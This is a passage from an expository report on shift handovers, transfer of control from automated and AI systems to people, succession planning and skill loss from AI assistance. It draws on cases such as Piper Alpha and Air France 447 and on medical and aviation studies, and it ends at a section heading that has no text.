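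When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that two appointed overseers might each leave the checking to the other, so adding layers does not always add safety. They also tried the framework on three other uses, including air traffic control, and found it helpful for working out who was responsible for what, but they did not measure whether it reduces errors. A cooperative could check its own layers by cutting the tool off from one feeder's data during a planned test, with the shift supervisor ready to step in, and timing how long each layer takes to notice.

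## Handover between shifts, from AI to people, and from expert to successor

When the operator dealing with feeder 7 goes home at the end of her shift, somebody else has to continue her work. A handover passes a task, with the information needed to do it, from one person or system to another. Control rooms and hospital wards have one at every shift change. In a takeover, a person must assume control from an automatic system during operation, sometimes within seconds. When an experienced operator retires, the handover to a successor can last years.

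In each case, the person taking over needs to know the system's current state, what is unfinished, what is likely to happen next, and who now has the authority to decide. The table gives examples from the Midwestern cooperative.

| What must pass | Shift to shift | AI to person | Expert to successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A crew has closed tie switch 14 by hand | Which switches the software has already opened | Which maps and sensors are unreliable |
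| Unfinished work | A line crew is still repairing feeder 7 | The steps left in the switching sequence | Map corrections that nobody has made yet |
| What to expect | High winds from 3 a.m. | How soon the next line will overload | Which circuits give trouble in a heatwave |
| Authority | The incoming operator, from a stated moment | The operator, once she confirms she has control | The successor, from an announced date |

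### The valve nobody mentioned

Piper Alpha was an oil platform in the North Sea. Its pumps sent condensate, a liquid that forms from natural gas, into the oil export line. On 6 July 1988, the day shift isolated pump A for maintenance on its motor coupling. Under a separate permit, the form that authorises a job, workers also removed the pump's relief valve and fitted a metal blank over the opening.

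Pump B stopped at about 9.45 that evening and would not restart. Liquid was building up in the system, and according to an incident summary by IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, this would eventually have shut down the whole platform. The night shift knew that pump A was out of service but believed the work on it had not begun, so they started the pump. Gas leaked from the blank and ignited. By 1 a.m. fire and explosions had destroyed the platform. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two rescuers.

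At the change of shift on Piper Alpha, the outgoing workers described the state of the pump job but did not mention the relief valve. *Remembering Piper Alpha*, a 2013 bulletin from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), adds that the valve work was also missing from the control-room and maintenance logs. Supervisors often left permits on the control-room desk at the end of a shift instead of returning them in person, and some workers already knew that handovers and log entries were poor. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* explains that the platform's system for organising permits would have kept the operators from knowing that the valve was gone. According to The Press and Journal, Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, also blamed the shift handover and the permit system. Investigators had little physical evidence and relied largely on eyewitnesses. They also found failings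 in the platform's design, training and emergency response, so the handover was one cause among several.

The night shift had heard accurate information about the pump that made restarting it look reasonable, and they had no reason to ask about a valve. An AI tool that wrote handover notes from the platform's logs would also have left out the valve. A program that listed every open permit for pump A might have caught the omission, but only if both permits were on a computer and named the same pump.

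### Structured handoffs in hospitals

Hospitals have the best evidence that better shift handovers prevent harm. Doctors changing shifts can use a routine called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by the receiver (*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*). In the last step, the incoming doctor sums up what they have heard so the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

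*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports that medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions after nine hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff program for residents (doctors in specialist training). Preventable harmful events fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. The study covered 10,740 admissions. Spoken handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before the change and 2.5 minutes after.

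The researchers compared each hospital with its own earlier record, so other changes could have contributed to the fall in errors. The rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100), which makes it less likely that the later patients were less ill. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation of real handoffs and a campaign to keep the routine going, so a plant that copied only the five headings might see much less benefit. It is unclear how well I-PASS works for experienced doctors, who may feel they don't need it.

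Results in nursing are similar. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* (2026) describes a children's service that combined a structured electronic handover form with a score that warns when a child is getting worse. Handovers containing an error fell from 18% to 7%, and the time to write the report fell from 4.5 to 2.1 minutes. The comparison group again came from an earlier period.

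I-PASS covers three of the four things a handover must pass on. The patient summary describes the patient's state, the action list covers unfinished work, and situational awareness covers what to expect. I-PASS has no heading for authority, presumably because the ward's rota determines who has it. A control room that adopts the format should add one, especially if software also has some power to act.

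### Notes that an AI system drafts

Writing structured notes takes time, and hospitals have begun using language models to draft them. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, on 1,500 records of patients admitted from a New York hospital's emergency department, and kept another 100 records for testing. Three emergency physicians then rated AI-generated and physician-written notes for 50 of the test patients. On a scale where 5 means no risk to the patient, the AI's notes scored 4.06 for safety and the physician-written notes scored 4.50.

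These scores are for a worst case in which nobody edits the AI's note before using it. In 13 of 150 ratings, raters found gaps in the AI's notes that could cause harm just short of life-threatening, and in 11 they found faulty reasoning that could do the same. They found no such gaps or reasoning in the physicians' notes. Invented facts were rare and minor. The three raters had helped to prepare the training notes, which might have made them generous to the AI, but they still preferred the physicians' notes. Automatic scores based on shared wording ranked the AI's notes well above the physicians', partly because they measured similarity to notes that the same team had edited.

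Genes, Simon and colleagues, in *Generative AI Summaries to Facilitate ED Handoff*, tested GPT-4 during real shifts in 2024. Emergency staff raised safety concerns about 3 of 50 summaries. Some summaries left out medicines or test results, and staff disagreed with how others described the patient's stability. The researchers did not ask the doctors who received the patients about the summaries.

Reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found missing information in 47 of 100 GPT-4 summaries and invented information in 42. The model produced about a third of the inventions by filling gaps where the researchers had blacked out private details, which would not happen in normal use. Most errors could do little harm. Two of the three most dangerous ones were omissions, including a failure to mention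 that staff had called an emergency stroke team.

Newer models are much better, but the two hospital studies from 2026 still found that the drafts needed checking. A discharge summary is also a handover, from the hospital to the doctors who will care for the patient at home. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received an AI-written summary for each patient every morning. In feedback on 100 summaries, the doctors reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and made-up information in two, and rated 88 as harmless even without editing.

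One summary correctly recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished the treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent a different problem. A doctor reading it might continue treating an infection that was over. One doctor rated the summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers later judged that it posed no risk, so experts can disagree about how much an omission matters.

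The doctors believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of at most three. The researchers think correcting a draft feels easier than writing one. Burnout scores fell, which may be a good enough reason to use the tool. However, a doctor who writes a summary from scratch has to review the patient's whole stay, and may remember things a finished draft would not bring to mind. But one summary did draw a doctor's attention to a patient's anaemia.

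The other 2026 study, *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, covers three hospitals in Taiwan where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted notes for nurses changing shifts. Average time per patient ranged from 3.45 to 4.32 minutes in the month before the hospitals introduced the tool and from 1.17 to 2.54 minutes in the three months after. The hospitals did not measure the quality of the notes or patient outcomes. The reported split between the AI's time and the nurses' time is less reliable than the totals, because the AI's share is 13% in every hospital, month and shift, which looks like an assumption rather than a measurement.

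In testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The hospitals stopped using it for vital signs and displayed the original readings instead. Control rooms should probably do the same with pressures, voltages and switch positions, because having a model copy a number that the display could show directly can only add errors.

Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. The logs don't record what they changed, or whether they confirmed the rest because the drafts were right or because they had only glanced at them.

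### Why omissions get through

Omissions in a handover note are harder to catch than false statements. If a note wrongly says that switch 14 is open, the incoming operator can compare it with the display or radio a crew. If the note does not mention the switch, she can notice the omission only if she already knows that the switch matters, and the person taking over is the least likely to know.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that AI checkers detected added or altered facts in medical notes more reliably than missing ones. They took notes that matched their consultations and made flawed copies, removing one fact from 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. Language models then scored the notes against the consultation transcripts. Across eight versions of the checker, copies with an added or altered fact scored below the original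 79% to 94% of the time. Copies with a missing fact scored below the original 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or asking several times did not make the checkers usable.

The program found omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. If 100 out of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, it would catch about 37, miss 63 and raise about 56 false alarms. Fox and colleagues also had to change its settings when they moved from their test notes to notes from commercial products, so a hospital or plant would have to adjust such a checker on its own records.

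The evidence about people is different. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements. The task was different, so the comparison is rough. People may be poor at spotting both kinds of error when the source is in front of them, and the incoming shift usually does not have the source. Piper Alpha's night crew could not have learned that the valve was missing by reading the log more carefully.

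The outgoing person is the better checker for omissions because she worked the shift. She should work from a fixed list, such as every open permit and every switch whose position changed during the shift, instead of reading the draft and judging whether it looks complete.

### Who writes and who checks

An experiment at the University of Colorado is useful for deciding which parts of the note to automate. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) had 13 students play a computer game in which they delivered medicines and messages to patients. After ten minutes the game stopped, and each student had five minutes to write a report for whoever would continue. The game's log recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations, so only the students knew what some patients had asked for.

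A program compared each of the students' reports with the log, looked for contradictions and had a language model write a combined report. The researchers estimated how much searching each report would save a successor. The median was 549 units for the combined reports and 159 for the students' own. The combined reports contained less false information, 46 units against 136. Reports from the log alone had almost none.

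Combining the sources therefore had a drawback, because the program could not check what only the student had seen. The researchers chose to count false information three times as heavily as missing information. With that weighting, the median successor would have lost 275 units of effort with a report from the log alone and 370 with the combined report. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reduced the loss for the combined report to 233, and to 203 when it received both sources and wrote the report in one step. All of these figures are estimates, because nobody in the experiment took over from a report.

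About a third of what the students wrote was advice rather than fact, such as "Focus on one patient at a time", and it earned no credit in the scoring. Bishop and colleagues suggest that software should reconstruct the current state and check it, while the person supplies intentions, strategy and warnings. The software would pass these on word for word and mark them as unverified.

The Taiwanese hospitals did nearly the opposite with the nurse's recommendations in the note. The old form had a blank field for them, but in the new one the model writes them and the nurse reviews them. A nurse who had noticed something odd about a patient could still add it, but a full page of sensible advice may make that seem unnecessary. A control room could show the software's suggestions only after the outgoing operator has written their own.

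The incoming operator then repeats the main points aloud, as in I-PASS, and says when she accepts control. *Shift Handover*, a wiki page on nuclear control rooms, also advises using AI summaries to supplement the conversation between crews, not replace it. The page offers no data, but the advice fits the hospital studies, in which people kept finding things to correct.

### Why takeover is slow

When an automatic system hands control to a person, there may be no time for a note. The person must notice the change, understand what the process is doing and what the system had been doing about it, then choose an action and carry it out. The equipment also needs time to respond. The takeover is safe only if all of this happens before something breaks.

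Most measurements of takeover time come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, in which drivers took just under three seconds on average to respond to a request to take control. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at another task, and faster if they had already practised a takeover. When nothing was urgent, drivers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) took about 2 to 26 seconds.

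These times mostly measure how soon a driver touches the controls, which is a poor guide to how well they drive. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to Manual*, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. A control-room operator has many more displays to read than a driver and may have to diagnose a fault she cannot see, so she will often need minutes. A pilot who has just woken from a rest break may need even longer.

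The loss of Air France flight 447 shows that a person can take control within seconds without ever understanding the situation. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot, which was conventional automation rather than AI, disconnected. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, one of the two co-pilots in the cockpit took the controls almost at once and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift.

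The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was in trouble. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data. It came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The captain returned from a rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

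The handovers conveyed almost none of the information they should have. The displays showed a series of fault messages, but none plainly indicated that the airspeed was unreliable. The BEA also found that the captain had left for his break without giving clear instructions and that the co-pilots had not explicitly divided the tasks between them. During the descent, one co-pilot took over the controls and the other took them back almost immediately without announcing it. The investigators also pointed to the pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, so a better message might not have been enough.

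### Designs that give people more time

Suppose an AI system keeps the water in a tank at 200 cm by adjusting a valve, and the plant shuts down if the level drops to 150 cm. A leak develops. Over half an hour the system opens the valve from 40% to 100%, which keeps the level steady, so the operator sees nothing wrong. Once the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall by 10 cm a minute. If the system hands over at that point, she has five minutes before the plant shuts down.

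With early warning, the system alerts her when the valve reaches 70%, which gives her 20 minutes instead of 5. *Take Over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) supports allowing more time. Drivers who got five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted faster than those who got seven, but generally made worse decisions. The drawback of early warning is that the valve will sometimes reach 70% for harmless reasons, which can lead to alert fatigue. Early warning would not have helped on flight 447, because the probes failed suddenly.

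In a gradual transfer, the person takes over one function at a time. For example, the operator might take the valve while the system continues to control the temperature. She has less to grasp at once, but the functions must be separable, and in a boiler the level and temperature affect each other. She must also know at every moment which functions are hers. The system must still be able to perform its remaining functions, which it may not be if it is handing over because it has lost its data.

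A safe holding state gives the person time by keeping the process safe while nobody makes a decision. A drone can hover, and switching software can stop after any step that leaves the line safe and display what it has done. Designers have to choose those stopping points in advance, because a half-finished switching sequence may be more dangerous than the state before or after it. Some processes can only approximate a holding state. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and an airliner cannot stop. But the procedure for unreliable airspeed was to set a known nose angle and engine power, and flight 447 would probably have flown on safely if its pilots had done little more than keep it level.

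The last option is to keep the person in control throughout, with the AI only advising. Because she adjusts the valve herself, she notices that it is opening further than usual and does not need to take over. This takes up her time and loses much of the benefit the plant bought the system for. Supervising an automatic system that she can veto does not have the same effect, because she would still have to notice and understand the problem before she could step in.

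The timing studies support early warning and practice, while the case for the other designs rests mainly on engineering judgement. A plant can still rule out some uses by comparing the time operators need with the time they have. If operators in its simulator need eight minutes to understand a leak and the tank allows only five, the AI should not have sole control of that valve unless a separate automatic protection or a holding state covers the remaining three minutes.

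### From expert to successor

A successor has months instead of minutes to prepare, but has much more to learn, and some of it will never be in a note. Suppose the senior grid operator from the earlier example, who teaches for one eight-hour shift a week, will retire in two years. The successor could take over in stages.

| Months | How the successor works | What the expert does | Reason to move on |
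|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Decides first, then compares the tool's answer and the expert's | Sits alongside and explains corrections | Corrections are rare, and the successor gives good reasons |
| 10–15 | Decides with the tool | Takes calls and reviews a sample of decisions | The successor catches errors planted in the tool's output |
| 16–18 | Decides without the tool, in the simulator and on quiet shifts | Reviews decisions afterwards | The successor can do the whole job unaided |
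| 19 | Takes a test | Helps to write the cases; somebody else marks them | A pass |
| 20–24 | Holds authority | Fills the gaps the test revealed | Retirement |

The test takes place five months before the expert leaves, so that the expert is still there to fill any gaps it reveals. Someone other than the expert should mark it, because experts are poor judges of what they have left out.

Working side by side will not cover rare events. At 45 weeks a year, the expert and successor would share 90 of the roughly 2,190 shifts that the control room runs before the retirement. If a certain kind of emergency happens once a year, they have only about an 8% chance of facing one together. They will have to practice for most emergencies in the simulator. The expert's past incidents, which interviewers may already have collected with the critical decision method, are good material for these sessions.

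A perfect test score is also weaker evidence than it seems. A successor who gets all 20 cases right could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%, because someone who is wrong that often would have a 5% chance of a perfect score. With 60 perfect answers, the limit falls to about 5%. Sixty simulated outages would take weeks, so the cooperative would do better to choose difficult cases, including some where a tool gives a wrong answer and some where a map omits a connection.

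A successor who has the tool from the first day may never learn to work without it, and month 16 would be late to discover this. Having the successor decide first in every stage reduces the risk, and so would a short unaided session each month. The cooperative could instead introduce the tool only after the successor can do the job unaided, but this would delay practice at catching the tool's errors and leave less time to use it alongside the person most likely to notice them.

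Some evidence supports parts of this plan. Training built from expert interviews improved the recognition of sepsis in a children's hospital, and the driving studies found that people who have already practised a takeover respond faster. Experiments give mixed support to asking people to decide before they see an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), three designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, one of which had them decide first, together reduced reliance on wrong advice. But in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Neither experiment involved training a successor. Support for the sequence as a whole comes from existing practice. The nuclear industry uses shadowing to pass on critical knowledge, and hospitals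 and airlines have long given trainees more responsibility as supervision decreases. A utility with several retirements ahead could learn something about staged transfers by using them for some successors, handling the others in its usual way, and giving all the successors the same test.

Authority is the easiest part of a handover to leave vague. The successor is formally in charge after month 19, but colleagues who have phoned the expert for 20 years will keep calling, and the expert will know the answer. The expert should pass each caller to the successor and listen in. Any question that neither the successor nor the tool can answer identifies knowledge that still has to be handed over.

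## Keeping people's skills when AI does part of the work

A successor who can do the whole job unaided when the expert retires may be unable to do so five years later if a tool has done most of the work since. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this deskilling happens with autopilots and the automatic controls of industrial plants.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the rest to people. The remaining work is mostly handling abnormal conditions, which takes more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. But people keep their skills through practice, and the machine now does the routine work that provided it. The better the automation, the less prepared the operator is when it fails. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated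 systems might need the most spending on training.

She expected both manual skill and judgement to decline. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only monitored the process for years may overshoot too, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. Diagnosing a fault depends on knowledge that people learn by acting and seeing what happens, and recall easily only if they use it often.

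The claim that machines leave people the hard cases fits conventional automation better than AI. An AI tool can handle some cases that are hard for people and fail on others that people find easy, as the algorithm in the Ohio State nursing experiment did. But rare emergencies provide few examples for training a tool, so control-room staff will probably still do much the same work Bainbridge expected. Her claim that such work needs extra skill is hard to dispute. The pilots of flight 447, for example, had to fly by hand at high altitude only because their airspeed readings had failed. Researchers have tested pilots and doctors to see whether skills fade without use.

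### What airline pilots keep and lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still sometimes practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon.

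The pilots' manual flying skills had held up well. With both aids off, they kept to 47 of 48 assigned courses during the arrival and strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in only five of 48 cases. They did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error, and three descended below the lowest permitted altitude.

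The researchers also disabled the warnings that identify failed instruments and then blocked the airspeed sensors, much as ice had on flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Bainbridge's argument therefore seems to hold better for diagnosis than for manual control. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues cite found the same pattern in pilots who had stopped flying for four months.

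Finer measurements do suggest that manual flying skill suffers. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues counted only errors beyond a threshold, such as 300 feet, so they could have missed smaller losses of precision like these.

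Neither experiment tested the pilots before they began to use automation. Some of the 747 pilots may always have been poor at spotting a failed instrument, and long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in more than how much practice they get.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more mind-wandering made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Following what the automation is doing may help pilots keep their skills, although attentive pilots may just be better at both monitoring and flying. Monitoring is hard to rely on as practice, because people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens, according to research Bainbridge cites.

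### Two colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors perform many colonoscopies, so researchers can compare how many adenomas they find with and without the software.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software then switched itself on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among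 endoscopists*, had Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations in total.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 earlier examinations | 6 with over 1,000 earlier examinations, 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Measure | Patients with at least one adenoma | Patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by eye |
| Before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, less experienced 31.9% |
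| With AI | 25.3% | Experienced 26.7%, less experienced 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, less experienced 36.3% |

In Norway, only the less experienced doctors found clearly more polyps with AI. When they later worked without it, they kept none of that gain once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. Their unadjusted average suggested a partial gain because the three who had found the most polyps before AI did most of the examinations in the last phase.

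The most important difference is probably when each team measured unaided work. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have searched less carefully when it was off without having lost the ability to search, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their last phase averaged about 117 examinations per doctor, so a poor first week could have gone unnoticed. An operator whose tool fails one night is in the same position as the Polish doctors and will not have a hundred cases in which to recover.

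The studies also used different measures. The Polish figure included adenomas of any size, and the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). If the doctors mainly missed small growths, the Norwegian measure would have understated the loss. Length of exposure is a less convincing explanation, because the Norwegian doctors averaged 134 examinations with AI, compared with about 39 in the Polish analysis. However, the Polish count leaves out screening examinations and the first 100 at each centre.

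Other changes could also have caused the Polish result. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided before AI was introduced. Either their own searching had worsened by more than the software made up for, or fewer of the later patients had adenomas. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex but had no record of how long each inspection took. In a reply to letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating.

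The Norwegian study also had limitations. The less experienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase.

The two results also conflict less than they seem. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI after it was introduced were between 0.53 and 0.89 times the earlier odds. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the range was 0.76 to 1.12. A true ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 24%, falls within both ranges.

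Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the effect of AI can't be separated from that of other changes. Neither followed doctors through years of daily use. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered three years and found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues note that over such a long period it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of time. All three studies concern something doctors find in roughly a quarter to a third of patients, so they provide little evidence about a fault that an operator meets once in ten years.

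### Novices who never learn

An expert who loses a skill may recover it with practice, but a novice who has always had AI help may never have learned it. None of the doctors in the two colonoscopy studies learned the procedure with AI from the start, so the evidence about novices comes mainly from schools and online experiments.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school pupils. Pupils who practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher than others while they had it, but 17% lower in a later exam without it. A second version of the tutor with guardrails on its help largely avoided this harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a similar trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. It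 cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

Part of the loss may come from reduced effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a side panel, which was removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had been given the AI solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had not. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and AI help kept some weak participants in the sample. When they screened everyone with a test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

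In that second experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may already have been more motivated. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, and the session took about 15 minutes. The participants could already do simple fractions, so some had probably stopped trying rather than lost the skill, as the Polish doctors may have done on days without AI.

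Some results point the other way. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which earlier AI use did not harm unaided performance and slightly helped less educated participants. However, the unaided questions were about the problem participants had just worked on with the AI, so they could have remembered the answer without getting better at solving such problems. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the AI may not have caused the difference. But their results with AI overstated what they could do alone, and a manager who sees only a trainee's assisted work would overestimate the trainee's skill in the same way.

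### A workforce without teachers

A workforce can lose skill even if no individual does. Suppose a control room has ten operators. Six learned the job before the tool arrived and handle 90% of test cases correctly without it. Four joined later and handle 60%, so the average is 78%. Over five years, four of the six veterans retire, and recruits who also reach 60% replace them. No operator's score has fallen, but the average is now 66%, and only two veterans remain to teach the other eight operators.

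Bainbridge was concerned that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Casner and colleagues found that pilots keep their manual skills, but they similarly caution that this assumes pilots master those skills first and may not hold if airlines cut back that training. All 16 pilots in their study had received it.

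No study here follows a workforce through such a generational change, which would take decades. The trade publisher Halldale reports in *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* that manual flying skills are declining even among experienced instructors. This is an industry judgement rather than a measurement, but if it is right, the decline affects everyone those instructors train.

### What the countermeasures cost

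The Midwestern cooperative from earlier sections can illustrate the time involved. It has ten operators and needs 1,000 switching sequences a year. An operator takes 15 minutes to write one and 6 minutes to check one the tool has written.

| Countermeasure | Extra staff hours a year | Unaided cases per operator a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tool off for one case in ten | 15 | 10 |
| Operator decides first in every case | 250 | 100 |
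| Four simulator days each | 320 | Chosen by the trainer, including emergencies |
| Unaided test of 20 simulated cases each | 50 | 20 |

Endoscopists can easily do some colonoscopies without AI, but they may miss more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points. If that gain held, a clinic that switched AI off for one examination in ten would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000.

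The Polish study also casts doubt on whether practising without the tool is enough to keep skills. After the software arrived, it was off for 648 of 1,382 examinations, far more than any clinic would schedule as practice, and the doctors still found adenomas less often than before. If their loss was real, unaided work alone did not prevent it. Bainbridge held that skill needs feedback, and a doctor who misses an adenoma in an ordinary examination doesn't find out. Practice sessions would therefore probably work better if someone reviewed the recordings afterwards. The cooperative could have a colleague compare the operator's sequence with the tool's.

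Airlines have the most experience with scheduled practice. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a non-binding bulletin, encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, under conditions the airline sets for weather, traffic and workload. It also advises airlines to monitor flight data for loss of precision. Halldale reports that pilots avoid practising because they fear being flagged by this kind of monitoring, so airlines would benefit from using data from practice flights only for training. Company rules also limit practice. In a 2019 survey cited in AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*, only 36% of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions.

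Practice must also include the part of the job that the tool has taken over. Casner and colleagues think that steering by hand while following the guidance display probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. Similarly, an operator who opens switches by hand in the order the tool gives does not practise deciding that order.

Simulators let operators practise emergencies that they don't encounter on quiet shifts. Bainbridge thought simple simulators were good enough for learning how a process generally behaves, but that practising faults that develop over time requires a simulator that changes with them. Because unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she advised teaching general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Repeating familiar failures may achieve little. In Casner's study, the seven pilots who said they practised puzzling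 instrument readings in their airline's training handled the three failures no better than the others. The study had only 16 pilots and relied on self-reported practice, so it is weak evidence against simulators, but it is a good reason to vary the faults.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer gives people practice during ordinary work. It has had mixed results in catching errors, and researchers have hardly tested whether it preserves skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes the closest support, a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while the AI assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, a large gain. However, writing a sympathetic reply is very different from restoring a feeder, and deciding first in every case takes up all the time the tool saves. The cooperative could reserve the practice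 for trainees and for sequences involving a tie switch.

Managers need to measure how people perform without AI to know whether their efforts to preserve skills are working. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend tracking results with and without AI as separate indicators. They regard some shift of skills as harmless if hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI fails, since doctors may put the effort they save into other parts of the examination. A hospital or plant would have to decide in advance which abilities people need in a failure.

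To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 80% correct, the cooperative would need about 200 cases in each round of testing, or 20 per operator. That is enough to judge the control room as a whole but not any individual operator. The first round should take place before the tool arrives, because nobody can measure the starting point afterwards.

Tests without AI can also show who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that people who use AI to support practice and people who use it to avoid practice can produce the same assisted work. Its findings are consistent with AI-free contests filtering out the second group but not the first, although practice records can't show directly how anyone used AI.

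### Why capturing knowledge can weaken succession

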